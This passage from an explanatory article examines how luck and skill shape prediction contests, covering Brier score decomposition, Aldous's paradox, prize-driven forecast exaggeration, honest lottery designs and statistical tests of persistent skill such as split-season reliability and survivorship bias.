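Contests need so many picks partly because each pick reveals so little about what the entrant believes. In a winner pool, a correct pick earns one point whether the team was a 51% favourite or a 95% favourite. Nearly everyone picks the 95% favourite, so entrants are more likely to be separated by the close game, whose result is almost a coin toss. Picking the underdog in the close game lowers an entrant's expected score by only 0.02 points, but the result changes the actual score by a full point.

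Forecasters with very different skill can even make identical picks. Suppose there are 100 games, half with a 55% favourite and half with an 85% favourite. Hana knows these probabilities exactly. Igor can tell which team is the favourite but not by how much, so he says 70% every time. In a winner pool, they would both pick all 100 favourites and tie every season.

If the contest used Brier scores, Hana would expect an average of 0.1875 and Igor 0.21. Over 100 games, that gap of 0.0225 is about 1.7 times its standard deviation, so Hana would finish ahead about 96% of the time. Luck still affects probability scores, sometimes a great deal, but they at least reward Hana's extra knowledge.

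Picks against the spread have the same weakness. The SuperContest recovers some of the lost information by letting entrants choose their five games each week, but this means entrants are judged on different sets of games.

Skill is hardest to distinguish from luck when events are rare. whirligigbear complains that after every American presidential election the press asks which forecasters predicted it correctly. With one election every four years, collecting the 617 predictions needed to confirm a 55% success rate would take almost 2,500 years.

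### The paradox of skill

Luck can also decide more of the ranking when entrants improve. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill and credits the idea to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould sought to explain why no major-league baseball player had batted .400 over a season since Ted Williams in 1941. He argued that players had become both better and more alike as teams recruited from more places and improved their training. When skill varies less, fewer players are far enough above the rest to reach .400 with some luck.

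The same can happen in an office pool. In the made-up pool from the first section, with standard deviations of 3 picks for true levels and 4 for luck, reliability was 0.36, and the better of two randomly chosen colleagues would finish ahead about 70% of the time. Suppose the weaker colleagues then start reading the same statistics as the stronger ones, and the standard deviation of true levels falls to 1. Reliability drops to 1/17, or 0.06, and the better of two colleagues finishes ahead only 58% of the time. Nobody has become worse at predicting football, but the colleagues now differ less in skill, while luck moves the scores as much as before.

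Some evidence from sport fits this account. *The Paradox of Talent* (2023) simulated professional tennis and found that talent mattered less to match results when players were closer in ability. Mauboussin writes in *The Success Equation*, as quoted by Farnam Street, that luck has contributed more over time in most sports, though not in basketball.

*Luck is Hard to Beat* (Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo, 2017) compared the spread of teams' points in sports leagues with the spread that luck would produce among equal teams. In Spain's top soccer division, removing only 3 of the 20 teams made the remaining results look like chance. This suggests that the other 17 were close in ability, but it doesn't show that they were equal, just as an unremarkable season of picks doesn't show that someone lacks skill.

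The share of luck in a contest therefore depends on its entrants as well as its rules. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, argue that this is unavoidable, and that the same game will appear to depend more on luck when its players have very similar skill.

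## Does the best forecaster usually win?

Even when a contest asks for probabilities, the best forecaster in a large field may have little chance of winning.

### How luck enters a probability score

MacKay separates luck from skill by splitting the Brier score for a single question into three parts. Let p be the true probability of an event, q the forecast, and X the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Then

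(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)²

The expected score is the sum of p(1 − p), the difficulty of the question, and (q − p)², the penalty for a wrong probability. The middle term, which MacKay calls the exposure, is luck, and it is the only term that depends on the outcome. It averages zero over many questions, but on a single question it can be much larger than the penalty.

A forecast of 50% has no exposure because it scores 0.25 whatever happens. For any other forecast q of an event with true probability p, the exposure has a standard deviation of |2q − 1| × √(p(1 − p)), which grows as q moves towards 0% or 100%.

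Suppose every event in a contest has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time, while Jana says 40% or 60% at random. Under squared-error scoring, her average penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 per question, but her score on each question varies by luck with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of her average score falls to 0.01, the same size as the penalty. She then needs luck of one standard deviation to catch the perfect forecaster, and will finish ahead about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions she needs two standard deviations, and her chance drops to about 2%.

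Counting Jana's correct guesses gives the same result. She scores 0.16 when the outcome falls on the side she favoured and 0.36 when it doesn't. If she favours the right side on 55 of 100 questions, her average is exactly 0.25, the same as the perfect forecaster's. She therefore beats the perfect forecaster if, by chance, she favours the right side on more than 55.

Small errors add so little to the penalty because each error is squared. An error of 5 points adds a quarter as much as an error of 10. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) finds the same pattern in betting. If two people disagree about a probability and bet at odds halfway between their estimates, the more accurate one's expected profit is proportional to the difference between their squared errors.

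### What 64 matches showed at York

Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real contest, so MacKay compares entrants with each other, using the earlier limit of δ/√N on how much luck affects the gap between two average scores. If forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, a lead of 0.02 is convincing after 100 questions. A lead of 0.005 would need 1,600 questions to be equally convincing, and a lead of 0.002 would need 10,000.

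MacKay won York's 2010 tournament by a Brier score margin of only 0.002 over 64 matches. If MacKay's forecasts typically differed from the runner-up's by 10 percentage points, luck alone gave the gap between their scores a standard deviation of about 0.0125, six times the winning margin. Even if they differed by only 2 percentage points, it was 0.0025, still more than the margin. York used the Brier score in one other tournament, and in both tournaments less than 0.01 separated first place from third. MacKay concludes that both winners were probably lucky.

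The rest of the ranking was only roughly reliable. The scores of the top 15 to 20 forecasters spanned less than 0.1. If 20 people are spread evenly over that range, neighbours differ by about 0.005, and two standard deviations of luck (0.025) cover about five places. MacKay estimates that the ranking could be trusted only to within three to five places either way, so it could distinguish someone near the top from someone near the bottom, but not the best forecaster from the third best.

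About half of these people also scored worse than 0.333, the score from giving all three outcomes equal chances. Forecasting only the historical frequencies, about 24% for a draw and 38% for a win by each side, would have scored 0.327.

### Aldous's paradox

The best forecaster's position gets worse as more people enter. Aldous simulated 300 contestants in the 100-question model tournament described earlier. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. A contestant with a 10-point error forecast either 10 points too high or 10 points too low on each question, at random.

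Between two of these contestants, the better one usually wins. A perfect forecaster beats someone with a 5-point error 73% of the time and someone with a 10-point error 87% of the time. Someone with a 10-point error beats someone with a 20-point error 92% of the time.

But when all 300 competed, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. Aldous calls this the prediction tournament paradox.

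The best forecasters' predictions are close to the true probabilities and therefore to each other, so they get almost the same score, as if they were a single contestant. Less accurate forecasters' predictions are more spread out around the true probabilities. Most of these forecasters score worse, but there are many of them, and a few will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most of the questions.

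A simpler version shows why the winner tends to come from the middle of the field. Suppose all 100 events have a true probability of 50%, as in Jana's contest, and there are 50 contestants at each of six levels of error. A perfect forecaster would score 25. The last column uses the earlier result that the best of 50 scores should be 2.25 standard deviations better than average.

| Typical error | Expected total | Standard deviation | Expected best total among 50 |
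|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.25 | 0.5 | 24.1 |
| 10 points | 26.00 | 1.0 | 23.8 |
| 15 points | 27.25 | 1.5 | 23.9 |
| 20 points | 29.00 | 2.0 | 24.5 |
| 25 points | 31.25 | 2.5 | 25.6 |
| 30 points | 34.00 | 3.0 | 27.3 |

The lowest total wins, and the winner will probably have an error of 10 or 15 points. Doubling the error doubles the spread of scores but quadruples the penalty. The added chance of a lucky low score therefore outweighs the penalty when the error is small, but not when it is large.

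Even with far fewer than 300 rivals, the perfect forecaster can be more likely to lose than win. Against ten people with errors of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 points, they would win only about 28% of these coin-toss contests, despite being the favourite against each of the ten individually.

### What the paradox depends on

The paradox disappears if nobody is very accurate. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 10–40 points, and then to 15–45, better forecasters were more likely to win, though the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might expect. The table suggests why. Going from no error to a 5-point error adds only 0.25 to the expected total, and the luckiest of 50 people can make up more than that by chance. Going from 15 to 20 points adds 1.75, which is too much for the extra luck to offset.

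Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. A contest on well-understood events may therefore be less likely to be won by its best entrant than a contest on obscure ones. In soccer, where anyone can look up the bookmakers' odds, many entrants may be fairly close to the truth. It is harder to say how close anyone gets on political events, and Aldous notes that it isn't clear what a "true probability" means for them.

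The paradox also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous regards as the more serious weakness of the model. Real entrants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose there are 100 events, each with a 50% chance of happening, and all 300 contestants overestimate every chance, each by their own typical error. If 50 or fewer of the events happen, the most accurate contestant wins, because everyone else overestimated by more. This happens about 54% of the time, whereas with independent errors the same contestant would almost never win.

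Aldous also tried a mixture in which half the contestants tend to forecast too high and half too low. When the contest included very accurate forecasters, one of the best tended to win if about as many events happened as expected, but a biased contestant could win if the outcomes were lopsided. Contestants' errors in real contests are probably partly shared, so the extreme result, in which the best forecasters never win, is unlikely to describe those contests well. The weaker conclusion, that the winner of a large contest is often not among the few best forecasters, is more robust.

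### How prizes distort forecasts

So far, everyone has been stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score encourages this if people want the best expected score, but a prize for first place makes them want to beat everyone else. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single event whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Saying 0% or 100% instead would give her a 50% chance of winning.

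People who agree about the likely outcome also have a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, respectively. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By saying 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, raising their own estimated chance of winning to 80%.

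Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the March Madness basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Prizes for several places have a similar effect. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time when forecasting honestly, compared with about 10% for an average entrant. Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once there were about ten questions.

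Even in a long contest, a forecaster who is far better than the rest should move their forecasts towards the others', which lowers their expected score but makes an upset less likely. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Their result contradicts Aldous's claim that honesty is the best policy in a long enough contest.

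For example, suppose Karl knows that the favoured outcome of each event has a 90% chance, while his rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If Karl says 90%, he beats them as long as fewer than 30% of the favoured outcomes don't happen. If he says 70%, he beats them as long as fewer than 40% don't happen. Monroe and colleagues show that moving halfway to the rivals' forecasts like this gives a better chance of winning than forecasting honestly, however many questions there are.

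However, Karl has little to gain from shading his forecasts, because with 32 questions he would already win more than 99.9% of the time with honest ones. The proof shows that a leader can have a reason to shade forecasts by 20 points, but the reason is so weak that many leaders might not bother.

With a few games left in the 2010 contest at York, MacKay was in the lead and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect it. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, who was in second place, had been submitting all along. Copying a rival's forecasts is the safest way to protect a lead over them, because identical forecasts get identical scores and the gap can't change.

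Entrants who are behind have the opposite incentive. MacKay expects people in second or third place to make more extreme forecasts near the end, perhaps saying 100% when they believe 55%, because they need something unusual to happen to win.

Monroe and colleagues find that two forecasters should both be roughly honest if they are close in ability, unsure what the other will say, and each have a reasonable chance of winning, between about 20% and 80%. But a typical contest has more than two strong entrants, and each must beat the luckiest of the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect good forecasters to exaggerate in most real contests. They also conjecture that with enough questions, the best forecaster may still usually win, even if strategic play distorts the forecasts.

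Exaggerating forecasts could still mislead anyone who uses the scores to measure skill. A person who correctly believes an event has an 80% chance but reports 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.20 instead of 0.16. Someone who does this on every question would look like an honest forecaster whose probabilities are 20 points off.

### Unpopular picks in bracket pools

In bracket pools, entrants can stand out from the field by choosing different winners. *March Madness and the Office Pool* (Kaplan and Garstka, 2001) starts with the simpler problem of scoring as many points as possible. A 64-team tournament has 63 games and about 9 quintillion possible brackets, too many to check one by one. The paper's method works up from the first round. For each team that could win a game, it adds the best expected total from that team's part of the bracket, the best expected total from the opponents'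 part, and the points for the game multiplied by the team's chance of winning it. Repeating this through the final finds the bracket with the highest expected score in a second or two of computing.

The method needs an estimate of each team's chance of beating each other team. Kaplan and Garstka tried three sources for these estimates: regular-season results, a published expert rating and Las Vegas odds. Over 188 games from four college tournaments in 1998 and 1999, the resulting brackets got between 108 and 111 winners right, or about 58%. Simply picking the team that the organisers had ranked higher got 106. (Random picks get only about a third right, since a team must win all its earlier games before a pick in a later round can be correct.)

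The calculations helped more in a pool with complicated scoring, which gave extra points for late rounds and for lower-ranked teams. Three of the six brackets that Kaplan and Garstka tested against that pool's 1998 and 1999 results would have won it. However, the test covers only two tournaments, and picking the higher-ranked teams would also have won in 1998.

The bracket with the most expected points may not be the most likely to win, because many other entrants may have made the same picks. Metrick found in *March madness?* (1996) that entrants pick the heaviest favourites too often, according to the review *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023).

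Suppose that 100 people enter a pool that only those who pick the champion can win, each with an equal chance. Sixty pick a team with a 30% chance of winning the championship, and five pick a team with a 15% chance. Each of the 60 then has a 0.5% chance of winning the pool, and each of the five has a 3% chance. The less popular team is half as likely to win the championship, but picking it gives an entrant six times the chance of winning the pool.

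In *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools*, Clair and Letscher (2007) model other entrants' behaviour to find the picks with the highest expected return. They report that these often earn many times as much as picks chosen to maximise the score. The best strategy depends on pool size, since an entrant with few opponents has less need to make unpopular picks. Kaplan and Garstka also recognised the value of such picks, but thought other entrants' behaviour would be hard to predict in very large pools.

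This might help explain an old joke, recounted in Significance, that the person who knows least about basketball always wins the office pool. Someone who doesn't know which teams are popular will pick more unpopular ones, and so may by chance use a better strategy than colleagues who pick the favourites.

Many people also enter more than once. *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (2024) cites a 2019 survey in which participants submitted an average of 3.7 brackets each. Each different bracket gives a person another chance to be lucky, so a list of past winners partly reflects who entered the most brackets.

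### Contests that reward honesty

Organisers could remove the incentive to distort forecasts by paying every entrant according to their Brier score. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this means many small payments, which cost more to administer and attract less attention than one large prize.

They also prove that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative if fixed rules determine the winner from the forecasts and results. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible winners, while an entrant can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do just as well as the honest one. Their solution is to choose the winner partly by lottery. For one event with n entrants, each entrant's chance of winning is

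(1 + the others' average Brier score − the entrant's own Brier score) / n

Entrants can't affect the others' average score, so they can raise their expected chance of winning only by improving their own expected Brier score, which they do by forecasting honestly. In the contest between Alice, Bob and Charlie, Alice's chance of winning rises from zero to (1 + 0.41 − 0.25)/3, or about 39%. Bob and Charlie each have about 31% before the result is known.

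However, the lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance. Honesty also improves an entrant's chance only slightly. If the true probability is 60%, an entrant who reports 50% lowers their chance of winning in the same contest by only 0.01 percentage points.

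For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. This method guarantees honesty only if news about one event doesn't change people's beliefs about the others. That may not hold in a soccer tournament, where people learn something about a team's second match from its first.

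The lottery method also needs a great many questions. In an extreme case, one person forecasts 100 events perfectly and 99 others are always certain of the wrong answer. The perfect forecaster can expect to win two lotteries and each of the others about one, but at least one of the 99 will probably win four or more.

Frongillo and colleagues calculate how many questions guarantee a good choice. Suppose an organiser with 100 entrants wants to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone were honest, choosing the entrant with the best total score would need at most about 1,500 questions. The guarantee for the repeated lotteries requires about 440,000. These are cautious upper limits, and a real contest might need far fewer. However, the target is also very loose, since a forecaster who is 30 percentage points off on every question is within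 0.1 of a perfect one.

Frongillo and colleagues therefore suggest accepting forecasts that are almost honest. One version of their method chooses the winner at random, with chances that rise steeply with the entrants' total scores. No single forecast changes those chances much, so exaggerating brings little benefit, and the number of questions needed grows about as slowly as it would if everyone were honest. If the organiser makes the chances rise more steeply, the top scorer is more likely to win, but exaggeration becomes more tempting.

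Simpler changes can also help. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the contest starts, so that nobody can react to the standings. But entrants then can't use later news, and at a World Cup they don't yet know who will play whom in the knockout rounds. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less of the leaderboard, which makes it harder for entrants to tell that they are far ahead or behind.

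After 2014, York switched to a logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability an entrant gave to what happened. Anyone who gives that outcome zero probability scores minus infinity. Some players still gambled everything near the end of the tournament and finished with that score. An organiser also can't easily combine this score with an honest lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no contest that makes honesty the best strategy can also reliably favour the entrants who are most accurate by the logarithmic score.

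## How can repeated contests reveal lasting skill?

We often can't tell from a single contest who its best forecaster is, but when the same people enter several contests, we can check whether those who did well keep doing well. Researchers use five main methods. Trying them on an invented pool helps because we know how much skill varies in it.

Suppose that 50 colleagues pick the winner of each of the 272 games in every NFL season. On average they get 65% right. Their long-run accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so a colleague one standard deviation above average would have a long-run accuracy of 67%.

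### Comparing the spread of scores with luck

The simplest method needs only one season. It compares how widely the scores vary with how widely they would vary if everyone were equally skilled. Because variances add,

variance due to skill = variance of scores − variance due to luck

Skill has a standard deviation of 2 points here, and luck has one of 2.9 points, as in the earlier 272-game example. If each colleague's luck is independent of everyone else's, the scores have a variance of about 2² + 2.9² = 12.4 and a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Subtracting luck's variance of 8.4 leaves 4, the true variance in skill. The season's reliability is 4/12.4, or about 0.32.

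With only 50 people, the spread of scores also varies by chance from year to year. A test at the 5% level would detect the skill in this pool in only about 64% of seasons.

A bigger problem is that colleagues mostly pick the same favourites, so their luck is not independent. Suppose that a typical pair disagrees on only 60 of the 272 games. The difference between their scores then has a variance of 60 from luck. Each person contributes half of that, so each has a luck variance of 30, or a standard deviation of 5.5 games. That is about 2 percentage points, the same as the standard deviation of skill, so the reliability rises to about 0.5.

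The scores in this pool would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, slightly less than the 2.9 points that luck alone would produce among independent entrants. An analyst who forgot about the shared picks would therefore attribute all the variation in scores to luck, even though half of the variance came from skill.

A formula from educational testing avoids this mistake. The University of Florida's *Formulae for Reliability Studies* lists it as Kuder–Richardson 20:

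reliability = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σpq/S²)

In the formula, k is the number of games and S² is the variance of the entrants' totals. For each game, p is the share of entrants who got it right and q is the share who got it wrong. Two randomly chosen entrants disagree on a game with probability 2pq, so Σpq is half the average number of games on which two entrants disagree. In the invented pool, Σpq is 30 and S² is about 60, so the formula gives 0.5.

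Even with this formula, a habit can look like skill. Colleagues who always pick the home team will do well all season if home teams happen to win unusually often that year. Their advantage will probably disappear the next year, so it helps to look at more than one season.

### Correlating two sets of results

The second method calculates the correlation between people's scores in two seasons. The correlation is 1 if the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If skill stays the same and luck in one season is unrelated to luck in the next, the expected correlation equals the reliability of one season's scores.

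In the invented pool, the correlation is 0.32 or 0.5, depending on how much the colleagues' picks overlap. An estimate from 50 people is imprecise, so if the true correlation is 0.32, the measured one will usually fall between 0.05 and 0.55.

Online games can measure lasting skill much more precisely. In Fantasy Premier League, people manage imaginary squads of real soccer players, who earn points for what they do in matches. *Identification of skill in an online game* (O'Brien, Gleeson and O'Sullivan, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the points totals of about 3 million managers in two consecutive seasons.

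An analyst with only one season can split its games into two halves, such as odd-numbered and even-numbered games, and correlate entrants' scores on the two halves. The split must be the same for everyone, or differences in difficulty will affect the comparison. The luck variance in an entrant's average score is twice as large over half a season as over a full one, so the expected correlation in the independent version of the pool is only 4/(4 + 16.8), or 0.19. This is the reliability of 136 games, so it understates the reliability of the full season.

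The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. As *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) states it, if a test has reliability ρ₁, a test n times as long has reliability

ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

Doubling the length of a half-season record with a reliability of 0.19 gives a reliability of 0.38/1.19, or 0.32, the expected value for a full season. The formula works because averaging n seasons leaves the differences in skill unchanged but divides the variance due to luck by n. The table applies the formula to longer records in the invented pool.

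| Seasons | Reliability if luck is independent | Reliability if pairs disagree on 60 games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 19 seasons in the first case and 9 in the second. The formula assumes that the added seasons measure the same skill equally well. According to *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, the formula can overestimate the reliability of a lengthened test, although the error is small for short tests of a single ability.

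### Predicting a winner's next season

To predict a winner's lead over the average next season, we multiply this season's lead by the reliability, a method statisticians call shrinkage. In the first section's office pool, the winner among 50 colleagues should finish about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. If their luck is independent, that is 7.9 points, so the winner gets about 73% of the games right. Multiplying 7.9 by the reliability of 0.32 gives an expected lead of 2.5 points next year, or about 67.5% of games right.

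This prediction is still uncertain because we don't know the winner's true level exactly and luck will vary next year. The winner has about a 78% chance of beating the pool's average again but only about an 8% chance of winning again, compared with a 2% chance of winning for a colleague chosen at random.

If pairs disagree on only 60 games, the scores are closer together and the winner will probably lead the average by 6.4 points. But the reliability is 0.5, so the expected lead next year is 3.2 points. A smaller lead can therefore be better evidence of skill if less of it comes from luck.

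Shrinkage also lets us compare records of different lengths. Suppose one colleague has played a single season and finished 8 points above average, while another has averaged 4 points above it over five seasons. If luck is independent from season to season, we should expect the veteran to do slightly better next year, finishing about 2.8 points above average compared with 2.6 for the newcomer.

### Ranking people first and scoring them later

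A correlation summarises everyone's results in a single number, so it doesn't show which people account for the persistence. A few careless entrants who finish last every year could produce a positive correlation even if everyone else were equally skilled. Researchers can check for this by grouping people by their past results and seeing how each group does later.

In a large version of the invented pool with independent luck, the first season's top tenth would beat the average by about 6.2 points that season and 2 points in the second. Without skill, their expected advantage in the second season would be zero. *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects*, a simulation study of investment funds, found that comparing the top and bottom groups was among the most powerful tests for persistence.

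*Beyond Chance?* applied this method to online poker. It ranked 36,570 players by their winnings over six months, in which each had played at least 1,000 hands, and then measured their winnings over the next six months. Winnings are measured in big blinds, a compulsory bet, so that games with different stakes can be compared. Before the site's commission, the top tenth won 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands in the first period and 5.1 in the second. The bottom tenth lost 36.1 and then 5.9. The top group still did better than the bottom group in the second period, but most of the difference between them had disappeared.

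The results also depend on how players are ranked. Of the players in the top tenth who kept playing, 13.6% finished in the top tenth again, but 12.3% finished in the bottom tenth. This was partly because people who played few hands or took large risks tended to have extreme results, good or bad. When the researchers instead ranked players by their average winnings divided by its standard error, which measures how much that average would vary by luck, 20.7% of the top tenth stayed there and only 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth.

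### Regressing new results on the record so far

Regression uses each person's record to predict their next result. For an office pool, the analyst could fit the equation

next score = a + b × average score so far

with every score measured relative to that season's pool average. If there is no skill, the slope b should be about zero. If skill is stable, b should equal the reliability of the past record. In the invented pool with independent luck, it would be 0.32 after one season and 0.49 after two.

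The past record must end before the result it predicts, or the same luck would appear on both sides of the equation. Records of different lengths also need different slopes, because a five-season average is more reliable than a single season's result.

In the poker data, the slope was 0.167, so a player who had won 10 big blinds more per 100 hands than another in the first six months could expect to win only 1.67 more per 100 hands in the next six. Past winnings accounted for 2.2% of the variance in later winnings, but with so many players this was still clear evidence of skill.

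Regression has the advantage that it can include information besides past results. Poker players who entered fewer pots and bet more aggressively also did better later, even after the researchers accounted for their past winnings. Levitt's study of football bettors combines regression with a comparison of the spread of their records.

### Simulating a pool without skill

The formulas above can fail when picks overlap in complicated ways or when some games are much easier than others. A simulation can keep these features of the real contest and remove only the skill.

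For the invented pool, the analyst keeps the real games and results. For each game, the computer takes the 50 picks the colleagues made and reassigns them among the colleagues at random. If 45 people picked Detroit, 45 still do in the simulation, but they are chosen at random. The computer adds up the new scores and repeats the process thousands of times. If the real scores vary more than nearly all of the simulated ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

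When pairs of entrants disagree on 60 games, the simulated scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 games, compared with 7.7 in the real pool. Fewer than one in 1,000 simulated pools would have scores as spread out as the real ones. An analyst using the simulation would therefore detect skill that an analyst using the binomial formula would miss. Researchers have used a similar method to test whether some economists forecast better than others.

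Shuffling the picks among contestants separately for each game breaks up people's habits, such as always picking the home team. To preserve these habits, the analyst can keep each person's picks together within a season and shuffle only the names from one season to the next. If the same names do well in successive seasons more often than in the shuffled data, habits that happened to succeed in one year can't explain the difference.

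### A split-season study of fantasy sports

*Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) used split seasons to measure skill on FanDuel, a daily fantasy sports platform. Players choose nine athletes within a salary limit and earn points for how those athletes perform in real games. FanDuel is not a fixed-outcome contest, because players choose teams instead of answering a fixed set of questions, and whether they win depends on their opponents. However, the same statistics can separate lasting differences from luck.

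The data covered two seasons of contests on baseball, basketball, football and hockey. The most popular football format had more than 300,000 players. Getty and colleagues noticed that people tended to quit after a losing streak, which lowered win rates in roughly the last five games of a player's record. This would make people who played only a few games look worse than they were, so the researchers dropped everyone's last five games.

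After this correction, the least active 90% of players won an average of 48% of the time, and the most active group won 61%. But that group had only 2 to 15 players in each sport and season.

To measure persistence, Getty and colleagues compared each player's win rate in the first half of the season, P, with their win rate in the second half, Q. Stable skill raises or lowers both, so it affects P + Q but cancels out of Q − P. Luck affects the sum and the difference equally. The study's measure, with more weight on players who had played more games, is essentially

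R* = 1 − (variance of Q − P) / (variance of P + Q)

R* is 0 for pure luck and 1 for pure skill. The University of Connecticut's *Rulon Formula* describes the same calculation as a way to find a test's reliability from its two halves. In the invented pool with independent luck, the variance of the difference is 33.6 and the variance of the sum is 49.6. R* is therefore 0.32, which matches the earlier estimate for a full season.

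On FanDuel, R* passed 0.5 when only people who had played at least about 5 games in basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football or 40 in hockey were counted. Above those thresholds, lasting differences between players accounted for more of the variation in win rates than luck did. In a simulated contest where 100 people each tossed 100 coins, R* was about zero.

Getty and colleagues also built 100 random line-ups for each day of competition and scored them using the athletes' real results. FanDuel's players beat the random line-ups from 62% of the time in hockey to 95% in basketball. This shows that choosing athletes sensibly helps, but not that some players choose better than others. The evidence for lasting differences between players comes from the split seasons.

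FanDuel supplied the data and paid for part of the research. It had an interest in the findings, because the legality of such contests in the United States often depends on whether skill outweighs chance. Getty and colleagues say that the company had no editorial control.

### When entrants leave

Getty and colleagues could correct for quitting because they had records of the people who quit. Many contests list only those who stayed, which can make skill look more or less persistent than it is.

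Suppose 100 equally skilled colleagues enter a pool for two years, each with a 50% chance each year of finishing in the top half. On average, 25 finish in the top half twice, 25 in the bottom half twice, and 50 once in each. If those who finished in the bottom half twice then quit and disappear from the records, 75 people remain. Half of the 50 who did well in the first year did well again, but all 25 remaining people who did badly in the first year did well in the second. From these records, bad forecasters would seem to improve and overtake good ones.

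Quitting can also have the opposite effect if some entrants' scores vary more than others'. Suppose all entrants are equally skilled, but each season half of them score 2 points above or below average at random, and the other half score 6 points above or below. Anyone who finishes 6 points below average quits immediately. Those in the second group who remain after two seasons have finished 6 points above average both times, so they look like reliable experts.

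Investment funds provide a real test because those that perform badly often close. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues studied 2,071 American funds, of which 1,346 existed at the end of 1995. The others had underperformed these survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out made performance look less persistent, as in the example of people who quit after two bad years.

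Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, describe a warning sign of false persistence. They simulated 600 equally skilled funds over four years and removed the worst 10% each year. When they split the survivors into two groups by one year's results, the better group also seemed to do better the next year. With eight groups, the results formed a J shape, in which the worst group later did better than those just above it. The worst group consisted mostly of erratic funds, and an erratic fund that survives has probably had some very good years. With real skill, later results should rise steadily from the worst group to the best. Hendricks and colleagues mention forecasting services as another case in which survival may depend on accuracy.

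Keeping everyone's results up to the day they leave only partly corrects for survivorship bias. *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects* found that losing poor performers distorts measures of persistence even when the data include those results. If someone leaves after a losing streak, their record also excludes any later recovery. In the poker study, only 20,632 of the 36,570 players were active in the second period. Those who played fewer than 100 hands in that period lost an average of 79.9 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 4.6 for the others.

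### Several entries and new names

All five methods assume that each person has only one record and shares it with nobody else. Suppose an average colleague submits four independent sets of picks every year and the organiser lists only the best. Luck alone would put that entry about 3 points above average each season. This advantage would look like lasting skill and would be larger than most of the true differences in the pool. The organiser can prevent this by averaging each person's entries or asking them to name one in advance. Getty and colleagues calculated the share of a player's entries that won in each contest, so someone with hundreds of entries in one game still counted once.

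Name changes cause a different problem, because if people start again under a new name after a bad season, no long record will include a bad season. In the poker study, each account counted as a separate person, so any players who did this could not be detected.

### Deciding who is skilled before looking at the results

Researchers can also mistake luck for lasting skill if they use the same results to choose the skilled group and to test it. O'Brien and colleagues divided fantasy managers into tiers by their final rank in the 2018/19 season, then showed that the top tier had outscored the others throughout that season. If people tossed coins to pick the winners of 272 games over an 18-week season, the luckiest tenth would finish about 14 correct picks above average, or roughly 0.8 a week. Their lead would appear to grow steadily, even though it was all luck. The correlation of 0.42 between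 seasons doesn't have this flaw.

In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, Levitt and Miles (2011) used published rankings and earlier tournaments to identify 720 entrants in the 2010 World Series of Poker as highly skilled before looking at the results. These players earned a return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while the more than 31,000 other entrants lost 15.6%. One large tournament accounted for much of the gap, but without it the skilled group still gained 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%.

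Levitt and Miles also criticise an earlier study for having data only on top finishers. Players who take big risks go out early more often, but do better when they survive. Among top finishers alone, they would therefore look more skilled than equally good but more cautious players.

### Skill that changes, effort and copying

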